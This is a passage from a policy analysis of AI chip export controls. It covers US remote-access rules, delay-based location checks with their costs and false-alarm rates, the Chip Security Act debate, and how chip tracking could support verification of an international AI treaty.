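- **Remote access.** Exporters need a licence if they have "knowledge" that advanced chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives significant computing power to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China or another country under a US arms embargo, or in Macau. BIS will decide case by case.
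- **Later changes.** If a data centre starts serving such customers after it has received the chips, its owner, its operator or whoever makes the transfer must get a licence.
- **Existing customers.** Data centres that already served them must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or face possible export restrictions.
- **Exemption.** The remote-access requirement does not cover commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social networks.
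- **Five more countries.** Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need a licence because of the risk of diversion. Companies with a US headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if the required reports are filed.

The last part is the most relevant to the smuggling cases, which involve Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. Of the three transit countries that C4ADS identified, only Malaysia is among the five, although the rule also restores older licence requirements for other groups of countries. A licence application lets BIS check the buyer and destination before the chips leave. An application alone would not have exposed Earthmade's allegedly false paperwork, but a missing reply from the declared site might have.

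The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for "significant" computing power as 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the bit length of the numbers it processes. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s, or 95 eight-GPU servers. The threshold applies to one data centre or to several that work as a linked system.

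Location data can help with part of this. If a registry and regular checks show that an isolated data centre has only 400 H100s, that data centre can't be above the threshold. For a site with 10,000, BIS needs to know who is renting them. The rule therefore requires data centres and exporters to investigate their customers, including who indirectly owns them, because a tenant registered in Singapore may have a parent company in China.

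Avellar and Grunewald propose auditing how much computing capacity cloud companies provide to each customer. They expect this to be moderately effective and fairly intrusive, and an auditor could still miss a customer's true owner. Several small contracts may also escape the rule. Under the terms Morrison Foerster describes, a Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of five unconnected data centres, 3,500 in total, without crossing the threshold at any of them.

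## Cost, benefit and the dispute over a legal mandate

BIS has a small budget and outdated technology, so time it spends on one kind of check is time it can't spend on another. In September 2026, Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen assessed for CSET whether location checks would be worth the money. They concluded that the cost would be feasible but "non-trivial", and that the checks would help by generating leads and making smuggling more expensive. Feldgoise told Tavenner that no one can know how much smuggling the extra expense would deter. He does not expect enforcement to stop all smuggling. The aim is to find and disrupt large smuggling rings, and an imperfect check can help with that.

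### CSET's assessment

Only physical inspections and delay checks met all four of the researchers' criteria (verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable). Feldgoise told Tavenner that all the other methods fell short on security, and that some also fell short on verifiability or accuracy.

To choose between the two methods that passed, the researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios and modelled each method's cost and the number of diverted chips it could be expected to find. Inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than delay checks in any scenario. However, this result depends on assumptions about smuggling and evasion that nobody can yet compare with a working system. CSET still wants a small number of inspections alongside the delay checks.

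CSET wants one body to track every chip through all its resales. If that duty passed from seller to buyer each time, a single dishonest or defunct reseller could interrupt the tracking. The certified third party would run both the landmarks and the servers that collect the reports.

CSET recommends a trial period before this central system, with each company using the method it prefers. BIS would then either require the best method or leave the choice open. During the trial, BIS would accept any method that meets all four criteria, which for now means inspections or delay checks. The trial would be most useful if every company reported the same measures, such as how often its system raised an alarm when all the chips at a site were present.

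One design question is where in the chip's system to put the signing function. R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2*, a critical commentary by Mark Dalton, describes how CSET compared three options:

| Where the signing happens | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Software on the server | Cheapest | Least secure |
| Firmware on the chip | Can reach chips already sold | A compromise on security |
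| New hardware | Most secure | No help with chips already sold |

CSET chose firmware. Dalton calls it only the least bad of the three options, which is fair, but any plan that must cover existing chips faces the same choice. Some controlled chips also lack the protected area that holds attestation keys, so they would presumably need inspections instead.

Avellar and Grunewald sound more confident in delay checks than CSET, which thinks the debate has neglected the method's shortcomings. They rate the checks' likely effectiveness as high, the same rating they give on-site inspections, and consider the checks far less invasive. Like CSET, they would still use delay checks as a first line of detection and send inspectors when something looks wrong. They also warn that any single method can probably be evaded.

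### What the checks would cost

The think tank IAPS has published two cost estimates that look very different:

| | IAPS, 2024 | Avellar and Grunewald, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the estimate covers | A software-only scheme, including several years of maintenance | Firmware development and a landmark network |
| Firmware | Part of the total | Under $1 million |
| Landmarks | No separate figure in the headline estimate | $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year |
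| Total over five years | Under $1 million, if "several years" means five | About $12.5 million to $63.5 million |

The most likely explanation for the higher 2026 estimate is that IAPS's headline figure leaves out most of the landmark network. The difference doesn't show that prices rose between 2024 and 2026, because Avellar and Grunewald credit both of their figures to the 2024 study. The 2026 estimate is the better guide to the cost of a permanent system, since landmarks need hosting, connections and maintenance for as long as the checks continue.

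The number of landmarks needed is also uncertain. IAPS thought several dozen would be enough to show that chips are outside restricted countries, while R Street Institute reports CSET's range as 39 to 500. The annual budget per landmark would be roughly $64,000 to $320,000 with 39 landmarks, or $5,000 to $25,000 with 500.

Even the top of the range, $12.5 million, would buy only about 420 chips at $30,000 each. It is also less than 3% of the $450 million that the Trump administration requested for BIS for the 2027 fiscal year. In Avellar and Grunewald's plan, the chip manufacturers would set up the landmarks instead of BIS. That would save BIS money but give the manufacturers control of the measurements for their own chips, a conflict of interest that CSET wants to avoid.

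Neither estimate covers the whole enforcement system. A regulator would also have to maintain the registry, ask owners about missing replies and send inspectors abroad. Owners would have to install updates and let the landmarks' traffic through their firewalls. These costs depend heavily on how many alarms the checks raise and how many are false.

### An invented example of the alarms

Suppose a registry contains 100,000 chips, of which 1% have been diverted. One round of checks raises an alarm for 80% of the diverted chips and 2% of those still where they should be. An alarm can be a suspicious delay or a missing reply. These numbers are invented, and no one has published real ones for a working system.

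| | Chips | Alarms | No alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diverted | 1,000 | 800 | 200 |
| Honest | 99,000 | 1,980 | 97,020 |
| Total | 100,000 | 2,780 | 97,220 |

The check catches most diverted chips and rarely flags others, but about 71% of its alarms are false. Only one chip in 100 is diverted, so even a low error rate among the other 99 produces more false alarms than true ones.

Repeating the checks can reduce the false alarms or multiply them, depending on the rule:

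| Rule for raising an alarm | True alarms | False alarms | Share that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| One failed check | 800 | 1,980 | 29% |
| Two failures in a row, if each check is independent | 640 | 40 | 94% |
| Two failures in a row, if most failures have lasting causes | 800 | 1,487 | 35% |
| Any failure in 30 daily checks, if each check is independent | 1,000 | about 45,000 | 2% |

The second row is unrealistically good, because silent chips and chips with permanently bad connections fail every time. The third row therefore assumes that all the diverted chips that fail once fail again, and that three quarters of the false alarms have a permanent cause, so a second check removes only about a quarter of the false alarms. If every isolated failure were treated as suspicious, as in the last row, nearly half of the honest chips would be flagged within a month.

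Grouping the alarms by site helps more. Suppose the 100,000 chips are registered to 200 sites with 500 chips each, and two sites have diverted all of theirs. Each of those two would have about 400 alarms. If the false alarms come from shared bad connections, they would affect about four whole sites. The regulator would have six sites to investigate instead of 2,780 chips, and would find diversions at two of them. Six sites picked at random would include, on average, 0.06 sites with diversions. Inspectors would still need to test the equipment, since auditors have mistaken replica servers for real ones before.

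If the false alarms were scattered at random, the two bad sites would be even easier to spot, because an honest site would have about ten alarms and a bad one about 400. But a smuggler could defeat this comparison by taking five chips from each of the 200 sites. That would add about four alarms to the usual ten at each site, little more than the normal variation of about three between sites. Grouping alarms by site is therefore a good way to find the large diversions that Feldgoise says enforcement should disrupt, but it is poor at detecting small thefts from many places.

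The results also depend on how common smuggling is. If 0.1% of the chips were diverted, a single check would raise 80 true alarms and 1,998 false ones, so only about 4% of the alarms would be true. Indictments and journalism have revealed more than ten smuggling schemes, but Feldgoise told Tavenner that it matters a great deal whether 50% or 90% of smuggling is hidden. Epoch AI found evidence of diverted or missing chips equivalent to nearly 300,000 H100s by the end of 2025. Its median estimate of the true total is 660,000, roughly a third of China's computing power, which would mean that a little over half is hidden.

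At the top of IAPS's range, the landmarks would cost about $15,600 a year for each of the 800 correct alarms, roughly half the price of a chip. If the registry held a million chips and the rates stayed the same, the cost per correct alarm would fall to about $1,600, as long as the landmark network did not have to grow. This is probably the main reason CSET expects delay checks to scale better than inspections, whose cost grows with the number of sites.

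### What the Chip Security Act would require

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and Representative Bill Huizenga sponsors the House version. The text has changed several times since, and *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. Within a year of enactment, the Secretary of Commerce would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered chips exported or re-exported to a foreign country, or transferred within one. The mechanism would have to let someone reliably verify, "to the maximum extent practicable", whether a chip has been illegally diverted, using techniques that are feasible and appropriate on the date of enactment.

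An earlier version, which the U.S. House of Representatives (2025) published in August of that year, required a mechanism "that permits location verification". The later wording focuses on detecting diversion, so an audit fits it just as well as a delay check. The August text also gave the Secretary a year to impose the bill's reporting duty on licensed exporters.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), from July of that year, lists the kinds of mechanism that would count:

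- periodic on-site audits or inventories at the approved destination
- periodic certifications by a company with its headquarters in the United States, or by its subsidiaries, that all the chips are accounted for
- ping-based location verification through a trusted landmark server
- other mechanisms that the Secretary approves

The second option is open only to a company that can show it has continuous and secure control of the chips. An American cloud company running its own data centre in Malaysia might be able to show this, but a company that had sold the chips to someone else could not.

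The bill known for chip tracking might not lead to any delay checks. Rehman, who acknowledges that she has no legal training, points out that any one of the options would be enough and that the Commerce Department would choose among them. She also objects that "periodic" audits need not be random or made at short notice, so a dishonest owner could prepare for them. The Super Micro case supports this objection, since the accused allegedly had time to set up replicas. She also complains that the deadlines are too long, but that depends partly on how soon one expects powerful AI, and the department could act before the deadlines.

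The flexibility helps isolated data centres, which could undergo audits instead of connecting their chips to a landmark. It also leaves room for the trial period that CSET proposes. But the one-year deadline would give BIS little time to compare methods before making its first choice, unless it wrote an initial rule that it expected to revise.

Supporters say the bill does not impose kill switches. CAIS Action Fund cites a clause in the bill that deals with kill switches and geofencing (restricting a device to a permitted area). Nothing in the July list involves switching off a chip, but its last item is open-ended, so the exact wording of the kill-switch clause in the final text matters.

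The bill was not yet law in early December 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved it unanimously in March (Avellar and Grunewald). In July, members of Congress moved to add three export-control measures aimed at China to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill (Cooper and Burke 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*).

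The latest sign of support came on 3 December, the day Nvidia's chief executive testified to the Senate Banking Committee. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes a Politico report that Scott, the committee's chairman, had for the first time signalled support for a group of bills restricting chip sales to China. Committee members want these bills included in the final defence bill. His support improves the Chip Security Act's chances, but negotiators can still change its wording or leave it out.

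Congress passes a defence bill nearly every year, which makes attaching other legislation to it attractive. The R Street Institute objects that attaching the Act in this way prevents proper debate on it. That worry seems reasonable, because the Act's effect depends so much on details such as who receives the alarms.

### Is it feasible?

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, opposed the bill and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But in November Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who cosponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review that when he discussed technical safeguards with Nvidia's representatives, their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays the interview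 and notes that the reaction he described goes further than anything Nvidia has said publicly.

Foster has a stake in the bill, and he said Nvidia never put anything in writing. Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm his account. The account is still plausible, because Nvidia has already deployed a fleet-monitoring service on more than 100,000 GPUs and a timed exchange has been demonstrated on H100s.

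The two statements may also be about different things. An engineer could truthfully say that a chip can respond to a landmark, even if a trade group asked to guarantee that the system will catch smugglers could truthfully call it untested. No public test has yet shown a real accelerator signing a timed challenge while someone tries to relay it. "Untested" is therefore mostly right about security, but "infeasible" looks doubtful as a description of basic operation. Infeasibility is a still weaker objection to the bill as a whole, which would accept audits and asks only for techniques that are feasible on the date of enactment.

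Supporters overstate their case too. CAIS Action Fund describes location verification as proven technology that companies can deploy at scale. Supporters can point only to proof that the parts work, mostly with cooperative owners and at accuracies ranging from a few tens of kilometres to well over a thousand.

Tech Policy Press argues that real-time tracking is not feasible at scale because it would need vast infrastructure, reliable international cooperation and intensive verification. The claim about infrastructure is hard to reconcile with a landmark network costing at most $12.5 million a year. The objection about cooperation is stronger, because a foreign government could forbid landmarks on its territory or refuse to let American inspectors follow up an alarm. The checks would then produce leads that nobody could pursue.

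Both sides have money at stake. Nvidia and the other members of the trade group sell the chips, and a mandate could drive away customers and take up engineering time. GeoComply urged Congress in February 2026 to pass the Act and make location verification a core element of export controls. The company's *Location verification for export controls* is a sales page that invites export-compliance teams to book a demonstration of such checks.

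### Security, privacy and trade

Dalton, writing for the R Street Institute, makes the most specific security argument against delay checks. A chip's protected area is meant to keep data safe even from the server's own operating system. To answer landmarks, it would need new code and a new way to receive outside messages, which Dalton argues would defeat its purpose. Attackers could also target the landmark network, which would have a path to every chip it tracks.

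The first part of the argument is a sound warning, because a firmware flaw shared by every chip could expose a great deal of confidential work. But the claim that the new path would certainly ruin the protection is too strong. GPUs with attestation already accept random numbers from outside and return signed reports. An ordinary program on the server could pass the landmark's challenge to the chip, so the chip would not need an open internet connection. The remaining risk would depend on how much the new code could do and whether outsiders could examine it.

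CAIS Action Fund replies that location checks would use attestation functions already built into modern GPUs. Those functions can provide the signature, but the reply omits the firmware update in Avellar and Grunewald's plan, which would add an interface for answering landmarks. Supporters would have a stronger answer if they could show results from an independent security review of that interface.

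The privacy dispute has a precedent in the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the US government promoted in the 1990s and that let authorities decrypt private messages. CAIS Action Fund rejects the comparison because the Clipper Chip used secret algorithms and was built to expose the content of messages, whereas software for delay checks could not read what a chip was computing. Reports to Congress would be unclassified, and companies would tell the government about a chip only after confirming a diversion.

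That arrangement protects customers' data but weakens enforcement. In the invented example, the sellers would receive all 2,780 alarms and decide which of their customers to investigate. BIS would hear only about the diversions they confirmed, and could not tell whether a low number meant there was little smuggling or the sellers had not looked hard enough. CSET's certified third party would remove the seller's influence, but would give another organisation the locations of the world's most valuable computers. As a compromise, BIS might see the number of alarms and how each seller resolved them, but not the location of every chip.

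Fears that chips will be disabled remotely are harder to settle with a clause in one law. IAPS wrote in 2024 that regulators might later be able to lock or slow down chips remotely by building on the same location checks. The bill does not require this, but a foreign buyer could still worry that a later Congress will.

China made its accusations against Nvidia in the summer of 2025, before any such law existed. Bloomberg's *US Explores Location Trackers for AI Chips, Official Says* (2025) reports that they concerned the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. In a statement that Schneier reproduces, the Chinese regulator attributed the claims to American AI experts. American proposals for tracking can therefore hurt sales of chips that have no tracking feature.

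CSIS raises the wider concern that enforcement built into the hardware could push buyers towards foreign chipmakers. The size of that effect would depend on whether those chipmakers can supply enough comparable products. A mandate might also help sales to places such as Malaysia or Singapore, if BIS became more willing to approve exports there once it could check on the chips afterwards. Nvidia plans to require its own monitoring tool at neoclouds outside the United States, though it has given no start date. Many of the affected buyers may therefore eventually face some form of location check even if Congress does not pass the Act.

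## From export control to treaty verification

A mandate under US law would apply to companies that buy American chips. Some researchers hope the same technology could later help governments check each other's promises about AI, such as a limit on the size of training runs. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight detailed proposals for international agreements or ways of verifying them, and seven include a registry of chip locations.

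Avellar and Grunewald see export controls as a chance to test such tools on a smaller problem. BIS and the chipmakers would learn how to keep a registry accurate, where to put landmarks and how to follow up an alarm, and treaty negotiators could adopt whatever had worked. Diverted chips are also hard to trace or recover, so any smuggling that location checks prevent now would make a later agreement easier to verify. If Epoch AI's estimates are right, China would already contain smuggled chips equivalent to at least 290,000 H100s when a treaty began, and their owners would have good reason not to declare them.

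*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes building an agreement directly on the export controls. Only countries that regulated AI under international safeguards could import the most advanced chips. The agreement would begin with unique chip identities and a registry, then add random audits and, later, security features on the chips. Importing countries would have reason to accept these checks as long as they could not get comparable chips elsewhere. Belfield notes that many steps in the AI supply chain depend on one to three companies, while each product controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group has six to 59 manufacturers.

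### When the party under inspection is a government

A smuggler has to hide from governments, but a treaty party is one. That changes almost everything the location check relies on:

| | Smuggler | Treaty party |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Rents connections | Can give orders to internet providers |
| Buildings | Uses commercial data centres and warehouses | Can close a site to outsiders |
| Chips | Buys them from a foreign designer | May make its own and issue their keys |
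| Landmarks and software | Has no say in their design | Can reject them or demand joint control |
| Main fear | Prosecution and loss of supply | Retaliation, or the collapse of the agreement |

Confirming a declared site in China would also be harder, because it would take landmarks inside the country or very good connections from outside. If a site lies midway between two foreign landmarks 2,000 km apart, and each reply takes 50% longer than it would through a straight fibre, the delays show only that the site is within 1,500 km of each landmark. Circles of that radius around the landmarks overlap in an area 1,000 km wide and about 2,200 km long, which could confirm the region but not the site.

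IAPS classes the harder treaty cases as openly adversarial, meaning that the actors do not fear discovery, and calls for "provably secure" hardware or software in those cases. For covertly adversarial companies, it calls only for "exceptionally secure" systems.

*There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, challenges that threat model. It argues that even a government that cheats on an agreement wants to stay hidden, so a verification system does not have to stop every attempt. Drawing on work by the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell, it says that cheating is not worthwhile if

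chance of detection × cost of getting caught > expected gain

If a government would lose five times as much by getting caught as it hoped to gain from a violation, a detection chance of just over 20% would be enough to deter it. A check with a 2% chance of exposing the violation each month would have about a 21.5% chance of exposing it within a year, if the months were independent.

This is a good reason not to demand perfection, but it holds only if the system has some chance of detecting the method used to cheat. A perfect copy of a chip's key passes a timing check every time, so repeating the check for a year would not expose the cheating. The consequences of getting caught are also uncertain. The other government may prefer to overlook an ambiguous violation if exposing it would end an agreement it still values.

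### Chips that a party makes itself

If a government's own companies make the chip, the factory could keep a copy of the chip's identity key. The government could then use that copy to answer landmarks from the declared site, without needing a laboratory to extract the key.

Chips that generate their own keys would prevent this, but the other government would have to be sure they work that way. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, a survey of ways to check chips from design through fabrication, finds that no single technique gives enough protection. It recommends combining several, having neutral third parties carry out checks, and reserving the strictest checks for the most critical chips.

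Inspectors could, for example, choose chips at random, take them apart and compare them with an agreed design. If 1% of a large batch had a hidden change, a random sample of 300 would include at least one altered chip about 95% of the time. If the whole production run had been changed, every sampled chip would contain the change, but the laboratory would still have to recognise it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists comparing a scanned chip with its design files among the problems that still need research.

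They also consider devices outside the chip, such as network taps that both sides have vetted. A similar device could respond to landmarks on behalf of a domestically made chip, so neither side would have to trust that chip's key. The timing would then locate the device, so inspectors would need a seal or other evidence that the chip was still attached to it.

A treaty that covered only American chips would miss a growing share of China's computing power if China's own chip industry caught up. How soon this becomes a major problem depends on how good Chinese chips get. Ansari cites assessments that range from "generations behind" in some key manufacturing technology to recent designs approaching parity with Western ones.

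### China's objections

China, for its part, distrusts American chips. Its cybersecurity regulator questioned Nvidia in 2025 about possible backdoors in the H20 chip, and Nvidia denies that its GPUs contain any.

Neither the accusation nor the denial proves what the chips contain. China may also have had commercial motives, since suspicion of Nvidia helps Chinese chipmakers. The episode is still evidence of what China would accept, because its regulator acted when location checks were only a proposal in Washington. The regulator would probably be at least as suspicious of firmware written to respond to American landmark servers.

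A treaty could meet some of these objections. Both governments could inspect the code and would be bound by the same rules. IAPS stresses that delay checks let owners make verifiable claims about their chips, and so do not allow invasive, unilateral monitoring. The treaty could require chips to answer landmarks and forbid any function that shuts them down remotely. Ansari notes that even Petrie and colleagues, who designed a leading proposal for secure AI hardware, doubt that fully automatic enforcement on the chip is feasible, partly because governments would see it as violating their sovereignty.

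China might also want something in return, such as looser export controls. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that if regulators could reliably monitor how chips were used, they would have less need to keep chips out of rival countries. They add that governments might need extremely high confidence before relaxing export controls. Location alone would not provide that confidence, since a chip at its declared site could be used for anything.

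The United States would have similar worries about China. American officials would have to let Chinese experts examine code that runs in the most sensitive US data centres, and perhaps let a Chinese machine operate inside them. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) calls this conflict between transparency and security the central political challenge for some agreements.

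### Declared and undeclared chips

Baker and colleagues divide treaty verification into two tasks. Inspectors would have to verify what each party says about its declared computing and check that nobody is using undeclared computing, whether in known data centres or hidden ones.

Delay checks suit declared chips because the registry gives the landmark each chip's key and expected location. An undeclared chip has no registry entry, so no landmark sends it a challenge. Even a complete set of correct replies therefore shows only that the declared chips are in place.

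The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) ran into this limitation in the late 1980s and early 1990s, when it relied heavily on routine inspections of particular facilities and failed to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme. Avellar and Grunewald recount that the agency then began to assess each country as a whole, using much broader information about its nuclear capabilities.

A comparable assessment for AI would start with very incomplete data. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but its catalogue of large data centres accounts for only 15% of those 20.2 million. They expect that further work could identify the owners of many of the remaining 4.5 million, leaving about a million unaccounted for. They treat that number as an approximate upper bound on the largest possible hidden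 cluster.

How easily inspectors could find a hidden site depends on its size. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, gives rough judgements that can be set beside Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis:

| Chips at the site (H100 equivalents) | Draft treaty | Koopmanschap and Barten |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Easy to find | Difficult to conceal, but not impossible |
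| 10,000 | Probably fairly easy | Mostly detectable by satellite, unless someone hides it |
| 1,000 | Unclear | Cooling equipment looks like that of a hospital or hotel |
| 100 | Finding sites smaller than this may become quite difficult | Fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |

The figure of 10,000 comes mainly from one open study of satellite images. Its software found every data centre above 10 megawatts, roughly the power that 10,000 H100s need, and missed all four smaller ones in its sample. Intelligence agencies may do better, but a government hiding a site would make their work harder.

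Small hidden sites would matter more if developers learned to train one large model across many locations. Harack and colleagues assume that this will become practical with little loss of efficiency, so their verification plans cover small data centres too. O'Gara and colleagues expect decentralised training to affect location checks less than other hardware controls, because a landmark can locate a chip whether or not the chip is working with others, but this applies only to declared chips. Ten secret sites with 1,000 chips each would be much harder to find than one with 10,000.

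*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that checks on declared chips cannot rule out research in small secret data centres. Such checks could still prevent the results of that research from being used on the largest clusters, which would almost certainly be declared. Delay checks alone could not do this, because inspectors would also need to know what the declared chips were computing.

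Location checks help indirectly with undeclared chips by making it harder to move declared ones to a secret site. Koopmanschap and Barten add that if inspectors tracked every new chip from the factory, they would have to search for hidden stocks only when the agreement began. Those stocks could not grow afterward, and could shrink as chips broke or inspectors found them.

Finding that stock would take other methods. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests using financial intelligence to trace purchases of chips and data-centre equipment, and rates this as highly feasible within a year. Governments may also have to search unusual places such as the seabed. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) notes that nobody had seriously investigated whether underwater sites were detectable, and considers heat, sound and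 images as ways to find clusters there.

### A hypothetical agreement between two states

Suppose two rival states, A and B, agree to keep their AI accelerators at declared sites. Each declares 200,000 chips, spread evenly over 20 sites. These numbers and rules are invented. The arrangement depends on the chips being able to sign or otherwise authenticate a quick reply, and no one has publicly demonstrated that they can do this under attack.

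1. **Inventory.** Each state gives the other a list of its chips, with their public keys and sites. Inspectors visit every site to check the first list.
2. **Landmarks.** Each site has a sealed cabinet containing two landmark machines, one built by each state. Both machines contribute a random number to every challenge, so neither state can predict it.
3. **Challenges.** Every chip receives a challenge once a day at an unpredictable time. It passes only if both machines measure a round trip of at most 0.5 ms.
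4. **Missed replies.** The owner has 24 hours to explain a missing reply. If the chip has not answered or been accounted for within seven days, the other state can inspect the site.
5. **Inspections.** Inspectors visit randomly chosen sites and connect directly to randomly chosen chips. Each state can also demand a few short-notice inspections of undeclared buildings.

The daily challenges would be a light load, averaging 2.3 a second across all 20 sites for 200,000 chips. A chip that replies within the time limit must be within 75 km of the cabinet, even if its reply travels at the speed of light in a vacuum, so a relay to a distant chip would fail. Someone who took over one of the two landmarks could not use it alone to clear a distant chip, because the other state's clock would also have to show a quick reply.

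| Step | What it would catch | What a state could still hide |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Declared chips that do not exist or are at the wrong site | Chips it never listed |
| Landmarks | Attempts by one state to falsify the timing alone | Tampering with the cabinet that both machines and the inspectors miss |
| Challenges | Chips moved more than 75 km away, unless someone has copied their keys | Moves within the same city, and what the chips compute |
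| Missed replies | Chips that disappear without an acceptable explanation | Working chips reported as broken, if nobody checks them |
| Inspections | Copied keys, missing chips and some undeclared sites | Small sites that nobody suspects |

Some chips would miss replies because they had broken. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 A100 and H100 GPUs in which operators physically replaced about 0.45% a year. At that rate, each state would replace 900 of its 200,000 chips a year, or two to three a day. If a state could write off chips without showing them to anyone, it might report twice as many failures as it had and divert 900 working chips a year. That is nearly enough to fill a site of a size that satellites struggle to identify. The agreement should therefore require each state to keep its broken chips until inspectors have examined them.

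A power cut or broken network connection could stop all 10,000 chips at a site from responding, and the other state might suspect that someone was moving them. The seven-day limit leaves time for repairs. A cheating state could stage such a failure to cover a move, but it would have to return the chips or face an inspection of an empty building. If a state refused the inspection, Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could treat the refusal as a breach in its own right and presume that the state was hiding something worse, as nuclear non-proliferation rules do. Export regulators have less leverage over a shell company, which can close.

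Inspectors could test a random sample of chips. As with altered chips, a sample of 300 would very probably expose a site where 1% of the keys belonged to absent chips. Avellar and Grunewald's random return requests could supplement these visits. In their export-control version, the owner has 24 to 48 hours to send the requested chip to a nearby American embassy or similar office. Rival states would probably prefer a neutral laboratory, especially for domestically made chips whose designs they wanted to keep secret.

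Inspections of undeclared buildings would be the hardest part to negotiate. Six of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include short-notice "challenge" inspections, but a government may refuse to open a military base or an intelligence agency's data centre. Exempting those places would make them the obvious sites for hidden chips, while including them could let either state use inspections to spy on the other. A yearly limit on inspections would reduce the spying but also the chance of finding a small site.

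### How recent reviews rate feasibility

Recent reviews seem to disagree about how ready this technology is, mostly because they rate different things:

| Review | What it rates | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Avellar and Grunewald | Delay checks for export control | Highly effective, possible in about a year |
| Ansari | Delay checks in software | Near-term, needing engineering but no basic research |
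| Ansari | Location checks with strong tamper resistance | Needs research and development |
| Baker and colleagues | Verification built into chips or attached to them | Probably evadable without substantial further research |
| Harack and colleagues | Rules on computing in data centres | Not verifiable today, but verifiable after five years of serious effort |
| Koopmanschap and Barten | Control of chips already under monitoring | Technically achievable |
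| Koopmanschap and Barten | Detection of hidden chips | Likely to fail first as the sites get smaller |

Both favourable ratings of simple delay checks rely heavily on IAPS's 2024 study, so they are not independent. Avellar and Grunewald describe their ratings as judgements rather than test results. The adversaries they considered include well-resourced buyers with links to a state, but not a government that makes its own chips and runs the network.

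Harack and colleagues are more cautious about what is possible now because they want to verify rules about what data centres compute, even where the work involves state secrets. Their proposal includes special verification hardware and a data centre that both sides have checked and can use to analyse sensitive records without revealing them. Confirming that chips are at their declared sites is a smaller task, and a system for it could be ready sooner.

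Koopmanschap and Barten's more optimistic view of monitored chips depends on a demanding system with on-site inspectors, cameras and, as a last resort, the power to shut a facility down. They consider only technical feasibility, not legal or sovereignty disputes. They also do not examine how the United States and China would each check that the other was enforcing the rules honestly at home, which is the main difficulty in the two-state example.

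Ansari thinks location tracking suits an agreement between two states. For a treaty among many, he puts more weight on inspections, control of chipmaking equipment, and ways to measure or prove what chips have computed. Inspections are possible now, but the most demanding hardware is years away. He estimates that chipmaking may stay concentrated enough to impose such hardware only until sometime between 2032 and 2036, so work started today might finish too late.

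Baker and colleagues think that whistleblower programmes and staff interviews could provide some assurance with relatively little preparation. How well these work would depend on how many people knew about a violation and how loyal they were. However, an employee could reveal a secret data centre that no landmark would contact.
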